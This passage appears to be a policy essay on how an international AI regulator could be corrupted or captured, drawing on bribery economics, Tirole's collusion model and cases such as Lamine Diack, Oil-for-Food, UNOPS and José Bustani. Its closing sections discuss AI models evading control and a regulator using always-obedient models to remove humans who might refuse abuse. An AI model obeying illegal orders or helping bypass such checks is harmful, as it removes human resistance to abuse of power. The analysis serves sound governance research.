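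Governments may want the secrets more than companies do. In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the inspection agency's knowledge. The agency was useful for spying because it had legitimate access to sensitive sites. An AI inspectorate would have the same kind of access to data centres, and an inspector who passed secrets to their own government might see it as patriotic.

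### When a bribe is worth taking

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how much a government would have to pay its enforcers to keep them honest. The resulting condition is easy to derive in a simple case.

Let *w* be everything the official expects to gain from keeping the post, including future salary, pension and prestige. Let *v* be the value of the best job available after a dismissal. Someone offers a bribe *b*, and there is a probability *p* that investigators find out, in which case the official loses both the bribe and the post. An honest official gets *w*. A corrupt one gets, on average,

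(1 − p)(w + b) + p·v.

Honesty pays if *w* is at least as large as this, which rearranges to

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

To deter an official who has a 20% chance of being caught taking a $10 million bribe, the post must be worth at least $40 million more than their next best job. The official would get away with it four times out of five, so the loss in the fifth case has to be at least four times the bribe.

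| Bribe | Needed if the chance of detection is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4 million | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| $10 million | $40 million | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| $100 million | $400 million | $100 million | $11 million |
| $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $111 million |

A fine *F* reduces the amount needed:

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p − F.

A fine of $15 million would bring the $40 million down to $25 million, but only if the official can pay it. An official with savings of $2 million can't lose much more than that to a fine. Prison can add to the penalty, though officials of international organisations often have some immunity from national courts.

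The formula also assumes that investigators recover the bribe. If the official's brother received the money and keeps it, the first term becomes *b/p*, and deterring a $10 million bribe requires a post worth $50 million more than the alternative, less any fine.

Pay looks even weaker as a protection with a realistic salary. Suppose the post is worth $2 million more than the next best job, and the chance of detection is again 20%. Without a fine, any bribe above $500,000 is worth taking. A company that expects to make $1 billion from an exemption could easily offer far more than $500,000. The official would turn down $10 million only if investigators caught at least 83% of bribes, and $1 billion only if they caught 99.8%. Good pay can protect an inspector from small bribes, but to protect decisions worth billions, the regulator would have to make detection very likely or ensure that no single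 official could deliver what the briber wants.

In AI, *w − v* could easily be negative, because the best engineers can earn more at a company than any international organisation is likely to pay. A public conviction would probably ruin an engineer's career in industry, but a quiet resignation might not. The incentive to stay honest also weakens toward the end of a term. The draft gives the Director-General four years, renewable once, so in the last few months of a second term the Director-General has little salary left to lose.

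To address the problem of departing officials, Becker and Stigler proposed a generous pension that anyone caught taking bribes would forfeit. High pay needn't cost the public much, because officials would pay an entrance fee to cover it. This might be practical for a police officer facing small bribes. For a regulator facing $10 million bribes, the fee would be tens of millions of dollars, which few honest experts could afford. A government or company might lend a candidate the money, and would then have bought some influence before the official started work.

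Becker and Stigler also suggested giving enforcers a share of any compensation due to victims. It is hard to see how this would work for an illegal AI exemption, since everyone might be a victim and the harm might not have happened yet. Enforcers who profit from convictions also have a reason to accuse innocent people.

An official can extort money from an honest company by threatening to report that its model showed worrisome behaviour. The company may pay to avoid a pause. If companies have to pay whether or not they obey the rules, they have less reason to obey them. Ordinary bribery also weakens the rules, because breaking them costs a company only the bribe.

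The formula doesn't describe the many officials who would refuse any bribe, but the regulator wouldn't know in advance who they were.

### How an inspector and a company share the gain

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied what happens when the inspector and the inspected party can make a secret deal. In his three-level model, a principal wants information, a supervisor collects it, and an agent does the work. With an AI regulator, the member states would be the principal, the Technical Body the supervisor, and the company the agent.

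In Tirole's example, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults to the owner, who sees only that the worker has delivered the parts. If the owner could observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, he could simply pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and reward the worker when the engineer found few faults.

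Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The engineer's salary is the same whatever goes in the report, so even a small favour from the worker can buy a good report. The owner could tie the engineer's pay to the number of faults reported, but the engineer and worker would then choose whichever report brought them the most money in total and share it. In this example the engineer is no use, so the owner wouldn't hire one. Tirole says this result is extreme. If the owner had some independent sign of quality, such as customer complaints, the engineer's pay could depend on that and inspection would become useful again.

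Suppose, for illustration, that an honest finding that a model is dangerous would cost its developer $100 million. The company can't safely hand over cash, so it offers favours that cost it twice what they are worth to the inspector. It could offer favours worth up to $50 million to the inspector and still come out ahead. If the chance of detection were negligible, member states would have to pay a bonus of more than $50 million for each honest report of danger to outbid the company, and that bonus would tempt the inspector to invent dangers.

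Tirole expected most secret rewards to be favours rather than cash, because favours are harder to prove. In American defence procurement, one of his main examples, contractors gave jobs to civil servants who had dealt with them, and sometimes took the blame for officials' mistakes. The government could often see these favours but not prove what they were for, because a contractor could always say that it had hired someone for their talent. An AI company could give the same explanation for hiring a former inspector, and the explanation would often be true.

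The company can also keep the inspector loyal much more easily than the member states can. It knows what the inspector saw, so it can tell from the report whether the inspector has kept the bargain. The states don't know what the inspector saw, and may need many years of reports to work out that something is wrong. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so the company and the inspector rely on the prospect of future dealings. Tirole therefore recommended rotating supervisors and using outsiders who would deal with a firm only briefly. He also thought secret deals helped explain why bureaucracies rely so much on impersonal rules, which leave officials with less to sell.

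Rotating inspectors and relying on rigid rules would both have serious drawbacks for an AI regulator. A new inspector might need months to understand a company's code, and would then be almost due to move. Rigid rules would go out of date as training methods improved. Tirole's evidence that such bargains happen is mostly anecdotal, as he acknowledged. His model explains how inspection can fail, but a designer can't use it to estimate how often it would.

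A company might prefer to pay an inspector not to run a test, because then there is no result to falsify. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to cover this deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. It found that the principal can ignore the problem if inspection is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities is expensive and may find nothing, so an AI regulator would probably have to worry about such deals. The sociologist Melville Dalton described a mild version of this practice in American factories, where safety inspectors usually telephoned before a visit so that they wouldn't see anything they would feel obliged to report.

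### Silence about doping in athletics

Lamine Diack is probably the closest real parallel to a corrupt AI inspector, because he took money to keep quiet about confidential expert findings. Diack was president of the International Association of Athletics Federations from 1999 to 2015. The federation could charge athletes with doping and remove them from competition. From 2009 it kept long-term records of athletes' blood values, which experts checked for changes that only doping was likely to explain. The public didn't learn of a suspicious record until the federation brought a case.

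By late 2011 the federation had suspicious records for 23 Russian athletes. Diack put his own legal adviser in charge of the Russian cases, and athletes paid, through Russian officials, to have their cases delayed or dropped. Liliya Shobukhova, a marathon runner, paid about €450,000 and ran at the 2012 Olympics. A Paris court later put the total at more than €3 million. The people it convicted included the doctor who had run the federation's anti-doping department, so the payments had reached the person whose job was to pursue the cases.

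The scheme came to light partly because one of its customers, Shobukhova, was banned anyway in 2014. She got €300,000 back from a company in Singapore. Her agent told an employee of the federation about the scheme, and a complaint reached the federation's ethics commission that April. The German broadcaster ARD made the story public in December, about three years after the scheme began. French police detained Diack in November 2015, after he had left office. The court sentenced him in September 2020 to four years in prison, two of them suspended. He appealed, and died in 2021.

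Diack admitted slowing the cases down, but said he did it to protect the federation's finances while it negotiated sponsorship with a Russian bank. He denied taking bribes. The court didn't believe him, but the head of an AI regulator who withheld a frightening test result could make a similar excuse, claiming to have done it to prevent panic or keep an important country in the treaty.

### The Oil-for-Food Programme

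The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme shows how the party under supervision can corrupt a system even if it pays only a few of the supervisors. From 1996 to 2003, the programme let Iraq sell oil despite sanctions and spend most of the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. UN staff and a Security Council committee reviewed the contracts, but Iraq chose the customers and suppliers.

That choice let Iraq sell oil slightly below the market price and secretly demand part of the difference back from buyers. It could also overpay suppliers for goods and collect kickbacks from them. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, found that Iraq made about $1.8 billion this way and that more than 2,200 companies were involved. Exemptions from AI rules would likewise be worth more than their official price.

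Some people on the UN's side also took money. The inquiry concluded that Benon Sevan, the head of the programme, had asked Iraq to allocate oil to a small trading company and received nearly $150,000 from the company. Sevan denied this. A UN purchasing officer, Alexander Yakovlev, pleaded guilty to bribery-related charges in 2005. According to Iraqi documents released by a US Senate subcommittee, Iraq also paid an inspector at an oil terminal about $105,000 to let a tanker load more oil than the UN had approved. The inspector worked for a private company that the UN had hired to measure the oil, so hiring outside inspectors hadn't prevented bribery.

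UN officials noticed the illegal charges on oil within months of their start in 2000, and the Security Council committee changed the pricing rules to reduce them. The full scale became clear only after the invasion of Iraq in 2003 opened the government's files. In January 2004 an Iraqi newspaper published a list of people and companies that had received oil allocations. Volcker's inquiry finished in October 2005. Several countries prosecuted companies. American prosecutors charged Sevan in 2007, but he was in Cyprus by then and never stood trial.

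Investigators got the Iraqi records because of a war. Without those records, they would have struggled to connect thousands of ordinary-looking contracts with secret payments. An AI regulator can't count on similar access to a company's or a government's archives.

### The investment scandal at UNOPS

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) manages construction and purchasing for other parts of the UN and for governments. Vitaly Vanshelboim was its deputy head and later ran a programme that invested UNOPS money in housing and renewable energy. He found and recommended investments but didn't have the final say over them. UNOPS put $58.8 million into companies connected with a British businessman, David Kendrick.

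According to the UN Dispute Tribunal, Vanshelboim and his family received at least $3.13 million in benefits from Kendrick and his companies. Vanshelboim could borrow up to $500,000 a year interest-free and didn't have to repay it until after he left the UN. Kendrick also sponsored the tennis career of Vanshelboim's son. When the son, surprised by the size of the sponsorship, wrote that he wasn't even a good player yet, Vanshelboim replied, "Part of my job is to make insane things happen." Money from Kendrick or his companies also paid for a Mercedes for Vanshelboim's wife.

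Before the money went out, a committee reviewed the deals and the head of UNOPS, Grete Faremo, approved them, which should have provided two independent checks. But Vanshelboim supervised most of the committee's members, who had little experience of complex investments. They told investigators that he put them under extreme time pressure, got angry when they questioned him, and gave them sometimes hardly any documents and sometimes far too many. Faremo trusted him because many colleagues believed that he had saved UNOPS from bankruptcy years earlier. The division head in the invented exemption could use all of these methods, and might also benefit from a reviewing committee on which few people understood the AI tests.

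Vanshelboim also lied about his interests. In March 2019 he wrote that he knew of no real or perceived conflict of interest involving one of Kendrick's companies, although he had signed a private advisory agreement with Kendrick 14 months earlier. The tribunal held that the undisclosed benefits were illegal gratuities, without needing proof that any particular payment had bought a particular deal. It also held that UNOPS wouldn't have made the investments if it had known about the benefits. This is a useful precedent because the favours Tirole described are so hard to connect to a decision.

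The private arrangements began in 2017 and became public in 2022. Lynch (2025) recounts in *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge* that the news site Devex and a blogger, Mukesh Kapila, first reported them, followed by *The New York Times*. UNOPS had begun internal audits in 2021, but Vanshelboim had assured colleagues that he had no incentive to support Kendrick's company. Faremo resigned, though nobody has charged her with wrongdoing. The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023.

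The tribunal upheld his dismissal in October 2024, along with a fine of one year's salary and an order to repay the $58.8 million. The penalty *F* is very large on paper, but Lynch reports that the UN had recovered only a little over $6 million of its losses. UNOPS's chief financial officer told the tribunal that "not even a single house was built". Vanshelboim maintains that the investments were corporate decisions and that the UN caused the losses by withdrawing. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025) records that its judges referred his appeal to a full bench in October 2025.

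The criminal case has moved slowly too. Spanish police arrested Vanshelboim in March 2025 on an American warrant, Newsday reported, and in October Spain's National Court approved his extradition on charges of bribery, wire fraud and money laundering. It was still unclear whether he had immunity as a former UN official, and the UN declined to say whether it had lifted that immunity. One of the 20 judges who considered his objections wanted to wait for official confirmation that the immunity didn't apply.

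### The cases nobody finds

The benefits that Vanshelboim and his family received came to about 5% of what UNOPS lost, and the payment to Sevan was tiny compared with the programme he ran. If the AI regulator's officials accepted similarly small bribes, companies could afford to bribe many of them. But these are only the cases that investigators found. Officials who demanded more money, or took it more carefully, may never have been noticed.

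The same problem affects any estimate of *p*. If investigators caught a fifth of all corrupt officials, there would be four unknown cases for each known one, but nobody knows whether the true figure is a fifth, a half or a hundredth. The known cases were probably also easier to detect than most. Diack's scheme involved 23 athletes and at least one dissatisfied customer, and Vanshelboim discussed his son's sponsorship by email. If an official granted a single exemption on technical grounds that most people couldn't follow, and was rewarded with a job two years later, there would be much less evidence to find.

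## How member states and AI companies could capture the regulator

A regulator could serve one company or government for years without anyone taking a bribe, so an audit for secret payments would not detect the problem. Its staff might, for example, avoid decisions that would upset a government that pays a fifth of their budget.

Capture is hard to define as well as hard to detect. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Under this definition, a company that persuades a regulator to drop a useless test hasn't captured the regulator, and neither has one that lobbies hard and loses. But people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts to name the goals of AI regulation, they got 14 different answers.

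### Why an industry might want regulation

Companies may capture a regulator to use its power rather than to weaken it. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it. A government can force people to obey, which no company can do. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought an industry would often rather have limits on new competitors than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it.

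Stigler's examples came mostly from American transport and banking. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. The limits tended to be stricter where rail journeys were short and the railways therefore had most to lose, and looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states. But road quality is a good public reason for a weight limit, so even Stigler's own test found that private interests were not the only influence.

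Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses very little. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little. Suppose a restriction on new AI companies costs each of 500 million users $10 a year, and five existing companies share the $5 billion. Each company gains $1 billion, enough to fund extensive lobbying, while few users would spend a day studying compute thresholds to save $10.

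The compute limits in the MIRI draft could keep newcomers out of the market. If a company had already trained a model above the Strict Threshold and could go on selling it, it would have a product that no newcomer could lawfully build. That would give it good reason to praise the limits, fund research on the dangers of larger models and oppose exemptions for anyone else. Its arguments might also be correct, so the regulator couldn't dismiss them just because they suited the company.

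Stigler's theory is too strong as a general law. A later commentary in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. The airline example also weakens his case, because Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and later abolished the Board. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a milder view, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that even rules that make people safer can favour large firms, which can bear the costs more easily. If every AI developer had to spend $20 million a year on secure facilities, outside tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while one with $40 million would spend half.

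### What AI companies ask for

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States and none of them working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three of the interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors, and in one of them an economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, could also put pressure on a central regulator.

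A central regulator might change what AI companies want. If the law allowed only a few large training runs, permission to do one would be valuable regardless of what the run cost. A company could then lobby for lax treatment of its own models and strict treatment of everyone else's.

The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of the 17 interviews), meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings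 on AI that year were with industry.

Even so, most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their answers help identify where to look for capture, but 17 interviews can't show how much of it there is.

Dependence on companies for information would probably be the hardest problem to escape. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge all make AI prone to capture. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, most of whom work for the dominant companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that European and Californian rules call for developers to assess the risks of their most advanced systems but largely leave the methods undefined, and that experts don't agree on the best ones. The first company to offer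 the regulator a workable method could therefore set the standard for everyone, and even in good faith it might recommend the tests it already runs, which its own models already pass.

### Staff and access at today's AI offices

People who move between companies and government can carry such assumptions with them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of tactics that can lead to capture. Ten involved people moving between public office and companies: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials still held stakes in companies while in office. The best-known French example is Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned him because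 he had lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

The counts don't measure how common capture is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers had picked 25 of the 100 articles from a collection about capture, and lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters. The coding also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 articles they identified no tactic in common until they discussed it.

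The evidence on the main government AI offices consists mostly of individual careers. At the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and chief technology officer Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. None of this implies misconduct. A testing body would be nearly useless without people who had worked on advanced models, and nearly all such people have worked for a large AI company.

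The EU AI Office supervised the experts who drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models, and industry took part in the drafting. Birhane and colleagues complain that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected that the large developers had their own workshops with the drafters. But these developers would have to follow the code, which was an obvious reason to consult them separately.

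In the United States, the pressure for change came at least partly from politicians. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which focuses on standards, innovation, and demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that CAISI has no power to make companies report incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) studied jurisdictions other than the United States and China, and found that almost all the evaluation bodies in its sample lacked the power to act on their own findings.

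Companies therefore have much less reason to capture these offices than they would have to capture a central regulator. One expert told Wei and colleagues that staff movement between agencies and companies could reach the scale seen in the defence industry once a company's survival depended on how an agency interpreted a single line of law.

### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which has roughly 170 members, already licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A private company needs a member state to sponsor it, and a technical commission reviews its application, largely behind closed doors. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. A company that convinced the commission would therefore probably get a licence.

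In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the Authority had given a Canadian company, now called The Metals Company, data on valuable areas of seabed reserved for developing countries. The company later gained access to such areas through small Pacific states that sponsored it. The Authority and the company denied acting improperly. Critics also objected that Michael Lodge, the Authority's secretary-general, had appeared in a promotional video for the company. In 2023 a German official accused Lodge of taking sides against governments that wanted to slow down mining. Lodge denied this.

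In 2024 Kiribati nominated Lodge for a third term, and he ran against Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer. The *Times* reported that Kiribati's ambassador had suggested she withdraw in return for a senior job at the Authority. It also reported that each side accused the other of paying for delegates' travel or for countries' overdue fees. Members with overdue fees can lose their vote. Lodge denied any part in the job offer and dismissed the other accusations against him as hearsay. Carvalho won by 79 votes to 34.

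The allegations don't prove capture. A fully captured regulator might have approved commercial mining, but the Authority had approved none by the time Lodge left, and its members were able to replace him. The case shows, though, how a company without a vote can gain influence through a small country that has one. An AI company could make a similar arrangement with a country that hosted its data centres. The Metals Company also sought a way around the Authority. In April 2025 it applied for permission to mine under the law of the United States, which has never joined the Authority. Carvalho objected that no country could authorise this alone, but the Authority could not stop the United States from considering the application.

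### How governments put pressure on an institution

Member states would have stronger tools than companies for capturing the regulator, because they would set its budget and choose its leaders. The World Health Organization cut its planned budget by about a fifth after the United States, its largest contributor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave. An AI regulator whose largest contributor threatened to leave would have to choose between upsetting that government and dismissing inspectors.

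A threat to leave would be even more serious if it came from a country with its own advanced AI industry. The health organisation can still fight disease elsewhere without the United States. But if the United States or China left an AI treaty and resumed training, the other would have little reason to stay. So the regulator's staff might overlook a violation, sincerely believing that nothing else would save the agreement.

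Governments can also lend staff to an institution. This is cheap for the institution and brings in rare skills, but the staff expect to return to their own government, which will decide their next promotion. American intelligence used the work of UN inspectors in Iraq for eavesdropping, and most of those inspectors were on loan from governments. The agency that replaced theirs hired its inspectors as UN employees. Borrowed staff would be tempting for an AI regulator too, since many of the people who know how to secure a data centre work for the national security agencies of a few countries.

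The appointments that governments fight over give them influence more slowly. Once a friendly official decides which experts to hire or which complaints to pursue first, the government that backed them may never need to ask for anything.

### What a vote is worth

Governments can also reward one another for votes. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used the fact that ten of the Security Council's 15 seats go to countries serving two-year terms. They compared each developing country's aid during its time on the council with the same country's aid in other years, using data from 1946 to 2001. In simplified form, their equation is

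ln(aid) = a + b × member + controls,

where *member* is 1 for a country on the council and 0 otherwise. The controls remove permanent differences between countries, along with worldwide and regional changes over time. For American aid, *b* was 0.466, and since e^0.466 is about 1.59, a seat came with 59% more aid.

Generosity could also explain an increase in aid, if joining the council made other governments notice a poor country's needs. So could a gradual rise in the country's importance, which might bring it both a seat and more aid. To test these explanations, Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how often *The New York Times* mentioned the council. Members got essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest mentions, and nearly 170% more in the third with the most. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they could hardly have known how much coverage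 the council would get during their term. Aid also rose around the time a country was elected to the council and fell back after it left, which fits vote-buying better than either alternative.

UN agencies also gave members more money in busy years. Most of the extra money came from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, over which the United States has long had great influence.

Kuziemko and Werker used data on who sat on the council, but not on how members voted. For *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions. Members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received more American aid and larger loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, while those that disagreed even once received no significant increase.

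| Money | Countries that received more | Increase | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | All temporary members | 59% | Kuziemko and Werker |
| US aid | Members in the busiest years | Nearly 170% | Kuziemko and Werker |
| UN aid | All temporary members | 8% (could be chance) | Kuziemko and Werker |
| UN aid | Members in the busiest years | 53% | Kuziemko and Werker |
| US aid | Members that always voted with the US | 42% | Dreher and colleagues |
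| IMF loans | Members that always voted with the US | 51% | Dreher and colleagues |
| World Bank loans | Members that always voted with the US | 51% | Dreher and colleagues |

The finding about loans is more worrying for an international regulator. The United States can't approve or block an IMF or World Bank loan on its own, but it has the most votes, both institutions have their headquarters in Washington, and their managers avoid proposing loans it would oppose. Dreher and colleagues found that the United States tended to reward friendly countries with its own aid and less friendly ones through the IMF and World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. An AI regulator that gave out computing time or access to models could become a similar channel for favours.

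The evidence has weaknesses. The 59% figure is only marginally significant, and the World Bank result doesn't clearly separate loyal members from disloyal ones. Countries might also vote with the United States because relations were improving for other reasons, although Dreher and colleagues got similar results after allowing for votes in the General Assembly. The IMF has publicly rejected a claim that it treated Tanzania leniently during the country's term in the 1970s. Dreher and colleagues partly agree about that case, since the IMF lent only about $10 million while American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million.

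The average country in Kuziemko and Werker's data received about $26 million a year in American aid, so an extra 170% would be roughly $45 million. If votes on AI cost about the same, four would cost about $180 million, while an exemption could be worth $1 billion to a country's leading AI company. The comparison is rough, because aid varied widely between countries and a vote on AI might matter more to the country casting it. It also would not apply at first under the MIRI draft, whose council would start with only the United States and China.

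### The removal of José Bustani

A government can also get rid of an official it dislikes. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and the destruction of weapons stocks. Its members unanimously reappointed him in 2000. By early 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, wanted him to resign. It accused him of mismanaging money, demoralising the staff and starting ill-judged initiatives. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, since inspections there could have weakened the American case for war.

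He refused to go, and an American motion against him failed in the organisation's executive council. The United States then called for a special meeting of all members, which dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the countries that took part voted to remove him. Many of those that abstained may have disagreed with the dismissal but decided that one official was not worth a fight with the largest contributor.

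Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The chemical weapons organisation argued that the tribunal had no authority over a decision by its member states. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected that argument and ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that international officials would have little independence if governments could dismiss them whenever they liked, and that Bustani had not had a proper chance to answer the vague accusations against him. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

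The tribunal did not decide whether Iraq was the real reason. Its ruling came 15 months after the dismissal, when the organisation had a new head and the invasion of Iraq had taken place. A Director-General considering a pause order against an American or Chinese company would probably remember that Bustani lost his job even though he later won his case.

### Governments' misuse of Interpol notices

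Some governments have used Interpol against their critics without controlling its leaders. Interpol helps police forces in its 196 member countries share information. A country can request a red notice, which asks police worldwide to locate a fugitive and, where their law allows it, make a provisional arrest. Interpol publishes more than 10,000 red notices a year. Its constitution forbids any involvement in political cases, but its staff learn about each case mainly from the police force that wants the arrest.

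In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer and critic of his government, when he arrived for his honeymoon. Bahrain had obtained a red notice for him, even though Australia had recognised him as a refugee and Interpol's policy rules out notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February 2019. China's notice against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, lasted roughly two decades before Interpol deleted it in 2018.

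Interpol replies that a red notice is not an arrest warrant and that each country decides what to do with one. It says most notices concern ordinary criminals, and that a special team now checks every request before publication. It has also strengthened the independent commission that hears complaints. These changes have probably prevented some abuse, but countries can still send alerts directly to one another through Interpol's network, and police may act on them before Interpol has finished reviewing them.

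A member of an AI treaty could misuse safety complaints to slow down a foreign competitor. Suppose a government reports that a foreign company is secretly training an illegal model and supplies intelligence that the regulator can't check. Ignoring the report might be dangerous, so the regulator orders an inspection and a temporary pause. The inspectors find nothing, but the company has lost two months and its rival in the accusing country has caught up.

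### When the institution develops its own goals

The regulator may also stop doing what any of its members want. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argued that international organisations often do harmful or self-defeating things repeatedly and survive anyway. They were criticising theories that treated these organisations as tools of governments, which implied that a body that no longer served its members would soon close.

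They traced the problem to the same features that make a bureaucracy powerful. People respect a bureaucracy because it applies general rules impartially and employs experts. Their respect lets it define categories, such as who counts as a refugee, that governments then use to organise their own work. But officials can become so attached to their rules that following them replaces the original purpose.

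An AI regulator would define terms like "safe" and "worrisome" from its first day. Suppose it hires thousands of people to count chips and measure training runs, and researchers then find a way to build dangerous systems with much less computation. Staff might keep perfecting their chip inventories because their training, promotions and annual reports all depend on them. A halt meant to end when researchers had solved the safety problem could also last too long, since the officials deciding whether it was solved would have jobs that depended on the decision. These officials could be entirely honest, and each would probably have a good technical argument for waiting another year.

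Barnett and Finnemore offer an explanation of how such failures become possible, but don't claim to predict when they will happen. An outsider would also struggle to tell an institution that had lost sight of its purpose from one that was rightly being careful. A regulator that kept a limit every AI company called outdated might be acting out of bureaucratic habit, or it might be successfully resisting the industry.

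### When the regulator coerces companies

Mehta worries about a regulator that is too strong for the companies it supervises. He proposes that national coordinators collect reports from AI companies about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that models are evading control, and require stronger safeguards as the risks grow. He warns that a coordinator could use safety reports to spy on what companies' models can do, force companies to help intelligence services, order them to build in backdoors, or punish those that fall out of political favour.

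For example, a company might report to the regulator that its unreleased model had found a serious flaw in a popular phone's software. The regulator should help the manufacturer repair it. But an intelligence agency with access to the report might ask everyone involved to keep the flaw secret so that the agency could use it for surveillance. If the company needed the regulator's approval for a training run the following month, the company would find it hard to refuse.

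Mehta also points out that a later government can inherit a reporting system that companies joined voluntarily, and use it for another purpose without changing how it works. His main evidence is how quickly American policy changed in 2025, when the Trump administration revoked the previous government's AI order and gave the Safety Institute its new role. That change shows that a safety body's goals can shift after an election, but not that anyone has misused safety reports. Mehta's coordinators would also be national. An international regulator might be harder for one government to take over, but it would hold the secrets of every country's companies.

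He proposes safeguards, including limits on what the coordinator may do with the data, but admits that they would only reduce the risk. Some remedies for capture by companies would increase that risk. A regulator with its own experts and detailed access to models would depend less on what companies told it, but it would also have more to spy on and more ways to threaten them. Companies that feared this would put as little as possible in their safety reports, and the regulator would be slower to learn about a dangerous model.

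## What changes if the regulator controls advanced AI itself

A regulator that only inspected companies could spy on them and threaten them. If it were also the only lawful developer of advanced AI, it could use its own models to do its work and would then need far fewer people. This matters because the weak point in the schemes described so far has often been other people, such as the testers in the invented exemption or the runner's agent who helped to expose Lamine Diack.

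### Fewer people who could refuse

Suppose a scheme needs the help of *n* people, and each of them has an independent chance *q* of refusing, leaking or resigning in protest. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If *q* is 10%, a scheme that needs 50 people succeeds about 0.5% of the time, one that needs 20 succeeds 12% of the time, and one that needs only three succeeds 73% of the time. In practice, people's decisions aren't independent. One resignation may encourage others, and a leader who has spent years hiring loyal staff may face no resistance. But the number of people needed usually matters, and AI that can do their jobs would reduce it.

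AI models could also refuse illegal orders. Developers already train models to turn down some requests, and a model that refused illegal orders reliably might be a bigger obstacle to abuse than a frightened employee. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. If a Director-General had a model that always obeyed, running more copies of it would add no protection.

AI companies have already handed a lot of their work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company adopted. The share of research and development work that AI led, with people supervising and approving the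 results, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

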